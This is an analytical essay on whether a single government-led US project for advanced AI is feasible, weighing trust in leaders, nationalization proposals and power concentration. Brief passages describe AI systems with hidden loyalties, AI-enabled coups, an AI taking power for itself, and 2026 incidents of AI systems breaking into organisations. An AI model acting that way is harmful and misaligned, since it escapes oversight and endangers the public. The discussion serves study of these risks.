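# A single government-led project for advanced AI: feasibility and trust in leaders

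## What a single government project would be, and whose trust matters

A single government-led project for advanced AI is one state-directed programme that carries out all or nearly all of a country's development of the most advanced AI. It is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. That year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the US government would end up running such a project.

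By December 2026 this had not happened. Private companies still built the most capable American systems and decided for themselves when to train the next ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off training its newest model by at least six weeks to improve its safety, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay. Under a single project, that decision would belong to officials, and ultimately to the political, military and security leaders above them. How far people trust those leaders therefore matters both to whether a state could set up such a project and to whether anyone else would tolerate it.

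### What the project would build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) calls this usage needless and confusing. For example, the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October coordinates federal AI policy and does not build superintelligence.

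Governments care about these systems partly for military reasons. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a possible US project that ultimately aims for a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage would be large enough to defeat or coerce any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. They do not assume that superintelligence would provide it. For example, superintelligence might be unable to stop a rival from retaliating with its surviving missiles.

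The corresponding worry at home is power concentration, in which so few people control AI and what it makes possible that courts, legislatures, rivals and voters can no longer check them. A coup is the extreme case. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also includes a slower form, in which people outside the project have much poorer access to advanced AI than those inside and so have less say over their own future.

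The most capable AI systems of late 2026, known as frontier AI, come from a handful of companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States, with Chinese developers behind them. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the American companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, though he is hardly a neutral judge. These systems already do much of the work of improving AI. The closest outside look is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models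 had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it credited AI with most of the speed-up. Staff who used the strongest unreleased model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this figure comes from informal polls and deserves little weight. People still direct the work. According to an Anthropic co-founder's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Some in the industry expect that to change soon. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief wrote in a November post, "Superintelligence is arriving."

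### A scale of state control

Regulation is the lightest form of control. The companies keep their property and their plans, and the law sets conditions. Amodei has proposed federal legislation of this kind. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and a regulator could forbid the release of one that proved too dangerous. The state could block products but would not choose what companies build. In December 2026, American practice did not go even this far. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) explains that the accord the companies had signed with Trump in September relied on self-regulation and on auditors whom the companies would hire.

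When a government contracts with an AI company, it is a customer with a great deal of leverage, but the company can still refuse its demands. By early 2026, Anthropic had deployed Claude in classified government settings with two exclusions: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats Anthropic's subsequent dispute with the Department of War as a test of who sets the limits.

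Soft nationalization reduces that freedom. It is strong state control over private AI companies through contracts, security rules or emergency powers, without state ownership. In a small example from mid-2026, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its model Fable 5 over a reported way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had judged the model ready for release and thought the problem was limited. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States and that outright seizure remains an option in a crisis.

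A state-directed merger would put the companies' frontier work into one programme under government command, while shareholders kept their shares. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) outlines a legal route to something close to this. The 1950 Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the government used those powers to take up the computing capacity needed to train frontier models, nobody outside its project could train one. Hastings-Woodhouse reads the Act literally and notes that the feasibility of such measures is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

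Full state ownership has advocates too. In an October column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers took him to be proposing a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he answered that the state should seize the companies and give the owners "$20 and bus fare".

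The scale measures control, which can be separate from ownership. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions two proposals that would separate them. Nonvoting shares would pay citizens part of the companies' profits but give the state no say in what the companies do, while a "golden share" would give the state a veto when public safety is at stake, however little of the company it owned. The term "soft" nationalization can be confusing because *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the free-market think tank R Street, uses it for equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, not for control without ownership.

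A government project becomes single when its domestic rivals stop, or nearly stop. That could happen under a merger or full ownership, and perhaps under soft nationalization if the state controlled enough of the computing power. Ownership alone is not enough, because a state could own five laboratories and let them compete, or build its own laboratory beside the private ones. A proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator takes the second approach. Lockwood (2024), who thinks the proposal badly argued, describes it in *A critique of the call for public AI* as a government system running from chips to applications that would compete with private industry.

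### Four relations of trust

Trusting leaders here means leaving a decision to them when you could not easily check or reverse it. Trust in government involves at least four relationships, and distrust has different effects in each, though people who argue about AI tend to speak of that trust as a single quantity.

The public's trust in its leaders takes effect slowly because it works through elections, legislatures and courts. People also weigh it against their trust in the companies. Ackerman wants the state to take over because he distrusts the companies' owners, while R Street wants the state to stay out because it distrusts political control. A voter may well distrust both, in which case their view depends on which worries them more.

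Scientists and companies can act on distrust much faster, since a researcher can resign and a company can refuse a contract. Anthropic's two exclusions covered uses of its model that it would not leave to officials. A military customer can reply, as The Cairo Review puts it, that a vendor should have no veto over lawful national-security uses. The problem also arises outside democracies. China can compel cooperation more easily than the United States, but a Chinese laboratory that lost its best researchers after a state takeover could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

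The ruler's trust in his own generals and security chiefs also matters, though it gets less attention in writing about AI. If the systems are as powerful as their builders hope, whoever runs the project from day to day may hold the means to displace the ruler. Rulers who fear this practise coup-proofing, which means making a seizure of power harder, for instance by dividing the armed forces into rival bodies. A single AI project does the opposite, because it gathers the tools in one place. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to include a division that prepares for high-stakes emergencies, including "internal power grabs", stolen models and foreign military threats.

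Foreign governments can build their own project or threaten to sabotage the American one, though they cannot vote on it or refuse to contract with it. Barnett and Scher think an American project might provoke China into either response. According to the Cairo Review, the more forcefully American laboratories claim that AI could have catastrophic military effects and that the United States must keep its lead, the more reason Beijing has to treat those laboratories as part of a national-security programme. If each side prefers mutual restraint to racing, but will race if it expects the other to, they are in a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt.

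Steps that repair trust in one relationship may damage it in another. For example, putting the project under a few loyal officers may ease a president's fear of a coup but make voters more worried.

### Intentions and competence

Someone who distrusts a leader may expect that leader to want the wrong thing, or to want the right thing and fail at it. Barnett and Scher include examples of both in their list of ways a US project could go wrong. One is an authoritarian seizure of power with the help of AI, which is a matter of intentions. In another, making AI behave as people intend turns out to be easy, but the project fails anyway because it is in such a hurry. In a third, the project fails because of distrust itself, as the government builds superintelligence but does not use it because of concerns about abuse of power.

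Distrust of a government's competence and distrust of its intentions call for different remedies. Better engineers help a well-meaning government that lacks skill, but they make an ill-meaning one more dangerous. A court or legislature that can block the government's decisions gives some protection against bad intentions, though it can cause delay in an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models. Their expertise addresses concerns about competence. Whether the board would do much to guard against bad intentions depends on whether a determined president would obey it, which has little to do with its members' qualifications.

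Competence also varies with the task. R Street expects officials to be poor at choosing which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations, several during tests of the systems' cyber abilities. Those incidents are alarming even if the companies' executives mean well. Companies may also need the state for at least one task, protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing them.

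### Three questions, and what could answer them

Whether a state would set up such a project is a separate question from whether it should. Barnett and Scher think it likely that the US government will pursue one, but they consider it too dangerous. Forethought disputes that centralization is inevitable. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that one project would probably do more harm than good because of power concentration.

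If people do not trust the leaders who would run a national project, they might prefer an international project, one AI development programme that several governments sponsor and oversee. Or they might prefer a moratorium, an agreed halt to developing AI beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. Either would need verification, a way for the parties to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Both would still involve leaders, and Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, warn that central control of computing power itself creates a major risk of authoritarian rule.

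No such project has been completed, so all the evidence on these questions is indirect. Strategic arguments based on incentives can show that a government would have strong reasons to act if certain premises hold, but governments often fail to act on such reasons, and Forethought labels its own analysis a rough research note. Formal models are stricter, because anyone can see which assumption drives the result and try a different one. But their inputs are mostly guesses, so they are more useful for estimating the direction of distrust's effect on a race than its size.

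Researchers can study real decisions in the history of weapons programmes. Comparing programmes can test whether rulers who feared their officers organised the work differently, although there are few cases and secretive regimes leave thin records. Archives give more detail about a single case. The papers of the American atomic project record what officials and scientists told each other in private, which is better evidence of trust than their public statements. But the bomb had no customers outside the state, whereas AI companies have cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products that a government takeover would disrupt.

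The conduct of governments up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence of what they will do, but it reflects the AI capabilities and level of alarm at that time. It is also not fully known. The Cairo Review notes that the full details of the Fable 5 dispute remain classified or contested. Surveys cover public opinion, but the answers depend on the wording. Expressing confidence in the army is not the same as agreeing to let it command a superintelligence, and a poll that finds widespread distrust does not show whether that distrust would deter a government.

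METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that inspection from inside would only partly fill these gaps. Anthropic invited METR in, then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to take much of the rest on trust. A government project, unlike Anthropic, could also classify evidence.

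## The argument that governments will take control whoever is in office

The best-known forecast of a single government-led project is *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay on the future of AI, *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Aschenbrenner expects the US government to end up in charge of the most advanced AI whoever is president. If he is right, distrust of leaders may affect the form the project takes but will not prevent it.

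### From military power to a government project

Aschenbrenner starts from the premise that superintelligence will determine military power. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive in a war, and that by the early 2030s the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete. His examples of military uses include superhuman hacking, new biological weapons, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could launch them. Much of the argument depends on this premise, because the government would have far less reason to take charge of superintelligence if it were very profitable but militarily unremarkable.

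Aschenbrenner then argues that private companies cannot protect superintelligence from foreign spies. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, and researchers also know valuable methods. He thinks that keeping out Chinese intelligence would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for the data centres. In his view, only the government could provide all this. He thinks security alone is almost enough to make a government project necessary, and he expects the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories to help trigger one.

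*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access. Outsiders can't easily check this. The more modest claim that companies need government help to keep determined states out is easier to accept, and the RAND report mentioned earlier supports it. But the government can help guard a laboratory without running it. Private contractors, for example, build secret aircraft under government security rules. The threat of espionage is therefore a strong reason for the government to protect laboratories, but a weaker reason for it to take control of them.

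Aschenbrenner's argument for government command, as well as protection, relies on safety. A company that wanted to use some of its lead to make a model safe would have to worry that its competitors would carry on. He thinks regulation would be too slow, because the situation might change every week. For example, someone might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests were ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrived that China had stolen the current model. He is not confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks competing start-ups would handle it worse.

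Aschenbrenner uses the Covid pandemic to explain how the government will move from indifference to control. In early 2020, American officials were still playing down the virus. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, with a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems, turning a minority view into a consensus. He predicts that in 2026 or 2027 people in Washington will ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that the project will be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He expects a few hundred researchers to then move to a secure site.

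He imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers, not soldiers seizing the laboratories. The relationship would be like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing. The companies would merge their work "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Private firms could pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. On the previous section's scale of state control, this joint venture is a state-directed merger.

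Even this softer version of the forecast depends on trust in the president more than it first appears to, because it needs many people to cooperate. Congress must appropriate trillions of dollars, companies must give up their independence, researchers must accept surveillance, and allies must pool their resources with Washington. Each step would be harder for a president these people distrusted. The government could compel some of the companies to cooperate, but it would be much harder to compel scientists to have good ideas.

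### Prediction and recommendation

Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He says a government project will happen, whether or not it should. But his remark about who is in office is part of his argument that it should. After listing tasks he thinks private companies can't manage, he concludes that "we will need the government", and adds in brackets, "Yes, regardless of the Administration."

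Barnett and Scher accept the prediction but not the recommendation, calling an American project likely but too dangerous. By contrast, Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March 2026 as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

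Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is inevitable, it should start early, because officials will need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and learn what they are dealing with. He treats when it starts, which allies join and whether it is competently run as open questions, but not whether to have a project at all.

This reasoning is only as strong as the claim that the project is inevitable. If the project is 50% likely rather than certain, an influential essay urging an early start might make it more likely, and someone who distrusts the leaders who would run it has good reason to argue against the project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* says that Aschenbrenner "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project, which seems fair even though he insists that he is mainly describing what will happen.

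### Who should be in command

Aschenbrenner's argument about command bears most directly on trust in leaders. He thinks that a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the US government. Officials, by contrast, work under a constitution, courts, elected legislatures and long-established norms, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century writer who defended institutions that had proved themselves over time. He says the special arrangements that AI companies invented to restrain themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back.

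He also points out that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to. To prevent this, Americans rely on one chain of command and the institutions around it, rather than giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals.

The argument is strong as long as those institutions work, but superintelligence might weaken some of them. Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that a chief executive who attempted a coup would not need the help of the company's employees, because AI would have taken over most of their work. A president whose AI had taken over the work of soldiers, analysts and police would not need their help either, and a general could not refuse an illegal order that did not have to pass through him. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that automated weapons could greatly increase the risk of democratic governments turning them on their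 own people to seize power, according to Truthdig's *Pete Hegseth Wants the Keys to the AI Doomsday Machine*.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for the same reason. A president can threaten a foreign capital with nuclear missiles but can't use them to run a tax office or find dissidents in a crowd, whereas AI could help with both. The limits of the weapons themselves may have done as much as good institutions to keep leaders from using them to rule at home.

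Secrecy would weaken other restraints. Judges can't easily review actions they don't know about, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project. He suggests involving Congress this time and having the Senate confirm the project's key officials. That would help, though a Senate controlled by the president's party might confirm people chosen for their loyalty.

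Part of the argument holds even if these restraints weaken. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a company with decisive military power would be alarming under any government. But the case for government command does not hold "regardless of the Administration" if the restraints depend on who is in office, for example on whether the president obeys court orders and appoints officers who would refuse illegal orders.

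People who distrust their opponents tend to see this at once. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June 2026 that nationalization would speed up "corporate-government fusion". Fortune (2026) reported that he considered a "central government AI" a bigger threat than a central bank digital currency and feared that a government could use it against conservatives. His own side held the White House at the time, so he was presumably thinking of later presidents as well.

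### Ackerman's case for taking the companies

Spencer Ackerman also wants the state to take over, but he starts from distrust of the owners. In his 2026 columns he calls the takeover a "sovereignty question" that the people must win, and the industry's leaders "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers". He writes that the public can't see inside the laboratories, so it can't tell whether they are building something that could kill everyone, inflating a financial bubble, or both. His argument doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is near, because he thinks the owners should not have it if they are right about its power and are deceiving people if they are wrong.

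He had explained the method in November 2025 in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an essay in his newsletter, Forever Wars. He expected the AI boom to collapse and the companies to ask for a bailout on the grounds that national security depended on them. He argued that the government should then act on that claim. Under the Defense Production Act, it could make itself their priority customer, pay them almost nothing, and put them into receivership. The military would take over running the data centres while the lawsuits went on.

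Ackerman acknowledges some legal obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and the following year Congress let the power to requisition property lapse. He answers that judges were reluctant to interfere with national security policy during the War on Terror and might be again. If they weren't, a president could add justices to the Supreme Court or threaten to do so.

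Ackerman's plan is an awkward one for a critic of the security state. It would put the Pentagon in charge of the data centres and weaken the courts that might restrain it. Yet he has written a book about how the War on Terror destabilised the United States, and he objects to AI partly because the industry is embedding itself in the security agencies. He deals with this problem by assuming that socialists would win power, redefine national security as the defence of democracy, and use the takeover to begin "defense conversion", the shift of military industry to civilian work. He admits that he has no full programme and that the idea has little political support.

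In the 2025 essay, there is a gap between the seizure and the conversion, during which the agencies Ackerman distrusts would run the systems. If the socialists then lost an election, their successors would inherit the AI and the new legal precedents. So his case depends heavily on who is in office and on their staying there. It also depends on the courts giving way, whereas Aschenbrenner relies on them to make government command safe.

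Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, make a milder proposal to nationalize the two companies if investors abandon them. They hope the models could then serve democratic values instead of profits. Others on the left doubt that a change of owner would do much. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies to a defence of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of the big laboratories into public ownership. It argues that AI exists to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and would continue to do so under the state.

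### What the Commission recommended

The idea gained official backing five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The report defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

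The measures were less dramatic than the name. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would fund those contracts. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system that puts defence orders ahead of others. The recommendation did not require the companies to merge or stop their own work, and it did not specify who would be in command. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that it came without specific funding plans. If Congress had adopted only the two measures, the government would have become a very large customer, and the result might have been soft nationalization, but not a single project.

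All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission voted for the report as a whole, not this item alone. They had held six hearings with 59 witnesses, one on emerging technologies and others on subjects such as the Middle East and unsafe consumer goods. The supporting chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, particularly where being first brings a lasting advantage.

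That may be true of AGI, but it needs an argument specific to AGI. According to The Decoder, the Commission found the two countries "neck and neck" across the technologies it studied, with the United States ahead in AI models. The United States had gained that lead without a government project. Even if the lead is worth protecting, the Commission would still have to show that central direction would protect it. Lovely calls the evidence "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

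Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, objects to the race to AGI itself, which he calls a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). He argues that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself until nobody could control it. He also complains that the report contains technical confusions and lacks expert input. Tegmark overstates his case when he calls loss of control almost inevitable, since researchers disagree widely about that. But if he is right, more trustworthy leaders would not make the project safe.

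In February 2025, Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little appetite for regulating the AI industry. A programme of contracts and funding would have helped the companies without adding new rules, so it fitted these attitudes much better than a government takeover would have.

### Military advantage without ownership

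Even if AI will be essential to military power, the state may not take over its development. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, as do the factories that make them, but no government moved all its electrical engineers to a secret site. Private firms developed much of the world's steel, explosives and computing. Armed forces buy these things on the open market, often as one customer among many, and keep only the last few steps of production secret. A rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers who understand them.

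Governments directly oversee an unusually large part of the supply chain for nuclear weapons. The case for expecting the same with advanced AI depends mainly on whether AI will resemble a bomb, which is dangerous as soon as someone has it, or electricity, which is useful to an army only when combined with many other things. In 2024 there was some evidence that it would be more like electricity. According to figures that Aschenbrenner himself cited, GPT-4 alone could solve about 2% of a set of real software problems, while Devin, a product that added tools and a working procedure to a language model, solved 14% to 23%. If most of the military value comes from additions like these and from secret data, the Pentagon can buy ordinary models and protect only the additions and the data.

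This reply has become weaker since then, as models have become much more capable. The 2026 incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations suggest that, for hacking at least, a general model may already be close to a weapon. The most capable models also depend on huge clusters of specialised chips, which a government can find and control much as it can control uranium enrichment. A spy could steal a model more or less by copying a file, which would be impossible with a country's electricity industry. These differences make AI a better candidate for state control than most earlier technologies, but they don't make it inevitable. Officials might act only after the methods and the chips have spread too widely for any one project to contain them.

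The state might take control of only the most powerful systems. A July 2026 Hindustan Times column, *AI wars*, predicts that governments will regulate the highest-end work or subordinate it to national security, while weaker models spread through the economy. *National Security Case for AI* (2024), the Vanderbilt proposal mentioned earlier, responds to the same fears by proposing a public system and utility-style regulation of private companies, instead of a government takeover of them. It quotes a 2021 federal commission's warning that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if it did not act.

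Central direction might also slow research. AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. A single project would have fewer rivals to learn from, and it might commit everyone to one technical approach that turned out to be wrong. Aschenbrenner, however, expects it to gain from combining the best scientists with every available chip. No one has tested which effect would be larger for AI, but it probably depends on whether progress is limited more by computing power, which a government can pool, or by new ideas, which often come from people who disagree with the plan.

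### An Apollo programme instead

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept that the government should lead a great national effort but want it to resemble the Apollo moon programme. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, so neither is hostile to the security agencies. They note that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The main difference was that the military ran the Manhattan Project in secret to build a single weapon, while civilians ran Apollo in public and produced technologies with many uses.

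They think secrecy would be self-defeating because people adopt technology only when they trust it. Their example is American nuclear power, which they say has caused 11 deaths in 70 years but lost public trust partly through its association with the bomb. They think a secret, military AI project would arouse similar suspicion and encourage a race with China in building power stations and data centres, which China does very well. Since they expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, they doubt that one secret breakthrough would bring lasting dominance, and they think the winner would be the country that used AI most widely.

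Their programme would fund education, safety research, energy, shared data, and technical approaches that private investors neglect, and would pursue diplomacy with China to prevent dangerous escalation. Much of this would be worthwhile even if AGI took decades to arrive. The programme would not gather the country's most advanced AI in one place, so it would not give a few officials the power that worries critics of a single project.

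Chessen and Martell's proposal is less convincing as an answer to Aschenbrenner's fears. They recognise that models costing $100 billion to train would need protection from theft, but openness makes that protection harder. If a stolen model could decide a war, the government would probably classify the most sensitive work, and the programme would start to resemble the one they reject. Their proposal fits a world where AI is powerful in the way that electricity is, while Aschenbrenner's fits one where a lead of a few months could be decisive.

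### The forecast and its dates

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner expected the government project to be under way by "late 26/27/28". As of December 2026, that period has only just begun and runs until the end of 2028, so the absence of a project so far doesn't refute him.

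The government has nevertheless done some things Aschenbrenner did not expect. He asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" and expected the answer to be no. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of the essay's predictions, that in November 2025 the Trump administration authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. A government preparing to keep superintelligence within its own borders would probably not have approved that sale.

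The forecast is also vague about what would count as success. At one point Aschenbrenner says only that the national security state will get "very heavily involved" in some form. Large military contracts and occasional government intervention might satisfy that description, so he could claim to be right already. His more detailed prediction is much easier to test. He expects the leading laboratories to merge their work, the core researchers to move to a secure site, and the government to take charge. None of this had happened by December 2026.

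## What one project does to the checks on leaders

If the American laboratories merged under government command, the president would control all their work through one organisation. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what that would change in a paper for Forethought, which compares having one Western (mostly meaning American) AGI project with having several. They are confident that American developers would race each other less and that power would be more concentrated, but they are not confident about the direction of any other effect.

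### Racing at home and with China

One project would remove the pressure on competing companies to neglect safety, but Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition also leads companies to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

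The effect on the race with China is harder to judge. A country with a long lead has less reason to race and more room to slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead. If, to take invented numbers, the lead grew from six months to nine, the project would gain three months for safety work. But if China responded by merging its own laboratories and made up four months, the American lead would shrink to five months, shorter than it was before the project.

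China might centralize faster than the United States, and it might try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Bureaucracy or a shortage of new ideas could also slow the project. Even a longer lead is useless if nobody is willing to give some of it up by pausing, which would be politically awkward for a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China. The combined effect is unclear.

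One commenter on the piece thought centralization would slow AI progress enormously, and that this was the most important consideration. Commenters also discussed nuclear fusion, where progress slowed drastically after supporters of one type of reactor won most of the funding. Another reader replied that fusion had lacked good enough magnets and materials, so the difficulty probably caused the centralization rather than the reverse. The example doesn't settle much about whether centralization would slow AI.

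### Protecting the models from theft

A single project would have fewer security systems for an intruder to defeat, more to spend on security than any one company, and access to the government's best protection. Hadshar and Davidson nevertheless can't say whether its model weights would be safer, because the weights would be a more valuable target. China might attack harder, and earlier, before the defences were ready. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. And the government could protect several companies without merging them, or require strong security from all of them. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger would do more to protect models from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to get past better defences.

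The project could not be kept secret. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, and everyone they asked agreed that China would notice its energy use. Spreading the computers over distant sites would not help, because intelligence specialists thought the links between sites would be too vulnerable. But the Harrises expect China to sabotage private laboratories too once they come close to superintelligence, so keeping the companies separate would not prevent sabotage.

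Some commenters thought the piece underrated the security advantage of a single project. Several companies are only as secure as the weakest of them, and each additional project adds people who might leak. This argument is strong when the companies are only a few months apart, since a thief who can't get the best model loses little by taking the second best. Another commenter objected to comparing the two arrangements on the same date. If the merged project moved faster, it would have less time to build its defences before reaching any given level of capability.

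### How the checks would weaken

Competing companies check one another, because engineers at one company can test a rival's product and their employer gains if they expose a fault. A single project would have no such rivals. This matters most for hidden loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve all its users but secretly favours one person or group. A judge or a member of Congress would be unlikely to notice a hidden loyalty, so detection would depend on independent experts. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would leave fewer such experts.

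People outside the project would also lose access to comparable AI. A company that holds back its best model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A single project with no rival could sell older models at a high price and keep the newest for itself. If a congressional committee then suspected officials of using the system to spy on the opposition, its staff would have to investigate with weaker AI than the officials could use to hide the spying.

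The project would also grow closer to the executive. As Hadshar and Davidson note, there is only one president. Five companies would have to share the White House's attention, while a single project would have all of it, along with government resources unrelated to AI. The government would also be less independent of the project than a regulator is of a company it fines, because a president who restrained the project would be restraining part of his own government.

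The last check to disappear would be the staff, because AI could replace the soldiers and analysts who might refuse to take part in a coup. This problem is central to Hadshar and Davidson's 2025 work with Lukas Finnveden on AI-enabled coups. They identify three dangers: AI workers that obey only the person at the top, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the abilities a coup would need. A company's chief executive could also have an obedient AI workforce, but a single project makes hidden loyalties easier to install unnoticed and exclusive access much more likely.

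Very few people could end up in control. One researcher told the Harrises that eventually only Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, might have access to the company's most advanced work. The Harrises write that in a national project, a political appointee with a four-year term might come to hold more power than any leader in history.

Such a leader might not need a coup. In an interview that Qureshi introduces, Hadshar describes how power could become extremely concentrated while elections continued but no longer mattered. She doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries, at human speed, will simply carry over to AI. A court that takes a year to decide a case can restrain a ministry that needs two years to build something, but perhaps not one whose AI workforce finishes in a week.

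A leader who attempted an AI-enabled coup might not keep the power he seized. One commenter on the 2025 work pointed out that he would have to trust the AI to take power for him, and could not easily use people to control the AI at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, this would be its best opportunity to take power for itself.

### "Probably net bad"

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad", because the benefits would be too modest to outweigh the concentration of power. They are surest that nobody should be very confident it would be good. They expect China to speed up in response, which would cancel much of the gain in safety. They think regulation could deal with the worst of the racing between American companies, and that the government could secure several projects if it wanted to. They also haven't seen a design that would stop a very powerful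 project from ignoring the rules meant to restrain it.

They say they could easily be wrong. For example, it might be possible to secure one project but not several, or China might lack the chips to speed up. The most important doubt is about how they weigh the risks. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%. They acknowledge that many people put it higher, and that they have not modelled the trade-off between this risk and the risk of dictatorship.

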